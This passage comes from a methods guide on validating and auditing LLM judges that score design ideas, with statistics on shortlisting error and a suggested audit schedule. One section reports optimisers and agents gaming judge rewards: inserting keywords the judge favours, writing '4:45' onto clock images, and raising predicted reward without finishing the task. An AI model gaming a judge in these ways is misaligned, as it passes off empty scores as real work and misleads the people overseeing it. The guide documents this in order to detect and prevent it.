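Correcting for the judge's average error does little for the score of any particular design. In the worked example, the correction turns a judge's score of 5.0 into 4.6, but the gaps between judge and expert scores still have a standard deviation of 0.93, so the expert's score could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 6. Subtracting the same number from every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so a shortlist of the top-ranked designs stays the same.

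Suppose the judge keeps the top 200 of 1,000 designs and an expert would have chosen 50 as the best. If both sets of scores are roughly normal, the share of those 50 that the judge discards depends only on the correlation:

| Correlation with the expert | Expert's top 50 lost | Designs the judge must keep to save 45 of them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random choice) | 80% | 900 |
| 0.26 | 62% | 760 |
| 0.55 | 37% | 490 |
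| 0.70 | 21% | 320 |
| 0.90 | 2% | 120 |

At a correlation of 0.55, close to the experts' own agreement on uniqueness, the judge misses 18 or 19 of the expert's 50 favourite designs. To keep 45 of them, it would have to send the expert almost half of all the designs, which would save only about half the work. This may still be worthwhile. A second human expert sorting the same designs would miss about as many, and some of the missed designs are ones that only this expert would have ranked so highly.

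Researchers can correct an estimate of how good a shortlist is. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) does this for the share of relevant items among the top results of a search. The corrected share still doesn't show which results are irrelevant or which relevant items are missing.

### When a validation expires

A validation covers one judge and one kind of design, and several changes can end it.

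A correction calculated for one version of a judge may be wrong for the next. In the first creativity run of the sketch-rating study, o1 scored the sketches 0.91 points higher than Expert 1 on average, and o3 scored them 0.57 points higher. A laboratory that kept o1's correction after switching to o3 would make every average about a third of a point too low. A new version of the judge is the easiest change to check, because it can rate the same designs and be compared with the existing expert ratings.

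A judge's reliability can change with the kind of design it rates. The judge in *TO-Agents* had some skill on phone stands but none on cantilevers. Agreement with human ratings can also drop when the new designs are of the same kind but more varied. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tuned a judge's prompt on 15 software directories until the judge matched human labels 80% of the time. With the same prompt, it matched them 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories.

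A scorer validated on human drawings may rely on a cue that means something different in a model's drawings. *PainterBench* (2026) used AuDrA, an automated creativity scorer trained on human drawings. Its scores correlated with the amount of ink at 0.69 on human drawings and 0.86 on drawings by AI agents. Eleven of the 14 models used more ink than the average person, one of them more than three times as much. If such a model started submitting designs, a scorer like AuDrA could rate them as more original just because they use more ink.

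### Designs optimised to please the judge

The most serious change happens when a designer or a program uses the judge's scores to improve the designs. The agreement with experts measured beforehand then no longer applies, for two reasons.

The first is ordinary selection. The highest-scoring of 100 designs is, on average, 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on the judge's scale. If the judge's scores correlate with an expert's at 0.55, the expert would on average place that design only 0.55 × 2.5, or 1.4, standard deviations above the mean, because part of its high score comes from the judge's error.

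The second reason is that optimisation finds errors too rare to appear in a validation. Suppose one design in 1,000 has a feature that makes the judge wrongly give it a 6. A validation with 200 designs has an 82% chance of containing no such design, and a single one would hardly change the correlation. A program that tries 5,000 variants has a 99% chance of finding at least one, and it will keep that variant because of its score. Optimisation can also produce designs unlike any in the test set, and the validation does not show how large the judge's errors are on those designs.

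The clearest recent evidence that optimisation can raise a judge's score without improving the result comes from outside engineering design. In *Test-time scaling of diffusions with flow maps* (2025), a program searched for images that a vision-language model would accept as a clock showing 4:45, and it found images with "4:45" written on the clock face. The prompt optimiser in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* learned that the judge rewarded certain keywords and put them into a standard opening for every answer, which raised the scores without adding any content. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) trained an agent on a nut-assembly task with a vision-language model as the only source of reward. The predicted reward rose during training, but the agent never completed the task.

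The scores can be informative at first. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), a study of image generators, the optimised score and a separate measure of quality rose together early in training. Later the separate measure stalled or fell, while the generator added unrequested people and drifted towards an anime style. *Step Back to Move Forward* (2026) compared two ways of training an image generator on 360 samples. People preferred the method with slightly lower reward scores in 68 to 73% of comparisons, depending on the question asked.

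Optimising against a judge can work. *ConceptMix++* (2025) used one model as judge to improve prompts for image generators and another to score the results. The gains were nearly as large as when the same model did both jobs, so they didn't come from one model's quirks. The second model can still share the first one's errors, so experts still need to rate a sample of the final designs.

Better questions also help. The clock researchers wrote longer prompts that ruled out obvious cheats, and they also split the question into several simpler ones and added up the answers. Splitting the question was more robust but needed more model calls. For a milk frother, researchers could ask separately whether the sketch shows a power source, a moving part that reaches the milk, and a way to hold the device.

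### An audit routine

The sample sizes below assume that the gaps between expert and judge ratings have a standard deviation of 1.4 points, close to the o3 judge's figure for creativity.

| Occasion | Expert ratings | What the sample can show |
|---|---|---|
| First validation | 200 random designs | The average gap to within 0.2 points, and a correlation of 0.55 to between 0.45 and 0.64 |
| Each new batch | 100 random designs | A half-point change in the average gap, with an 83% chance of detecting it |
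| New judge version | None, since the judge rates the 200 saved designs again | Changes in bias, correlation and error on the same designs |
| New generator or kind of design | 100 random designs from each | The average gap to within 0.3 points |
| Shortlisting | 150 random rejected designs | If none is top quality, that at most about 2% of the rejected designs are |
| Optimisation | 30 of the newest designs at each stage | The average gap to within 0.5 points |

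The ratings for each batch can also be used to correct that batch's average, so the audit adds no work to a study that already uses prediction-powered inference. With 50 ratings instead of 100, the chance of detecting a half-point change falls to about 62%.

Small samples of rejected designs are particularly misleading. In the screening example with a correlation of 0.55, the 18 or 19 lost favourites are among 800 rejected designs. An expert who checked 60 of the 800 would find none of the favourites about one time in four, and might conclude that the judge had missed nothing.

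Researchers should decide in advance which results would lead them to suspend the judge, such as an average gap outside the margin or a correlation below 0.45. During optimisation, a judge's score that keeps rising after the experts' scores have stopped rising is a warning sign. Once anyone tunes a prompt on the saved designs, the next validation needs a new set.

### What to report

Arawjo's checklist for studies that mix human and model ratings covers the judge, the sampling and the correction. With additions for design research, a report should state:

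- what the judge's scores were used for, and which ratings came from experts
- the setup fixed before the first score (experts, model version, prompt, settings and tuning designs), with the dates of the runs
- how the researchers drew the designs for expert rating, including any departure from random sampling
- the judge's error and correlation for each criterion and group, next to the expert baseline and the constant rater
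- the corrected estimate with its interval and effective number of ratings, next to the estimate from the experts alone
- for a shortlist, how many rejected designs the experts checked and what they found
- whether anyone used the judge's scores to select or improve the designs before the final rating
- the date of the last audit, and the changes that would require a new one
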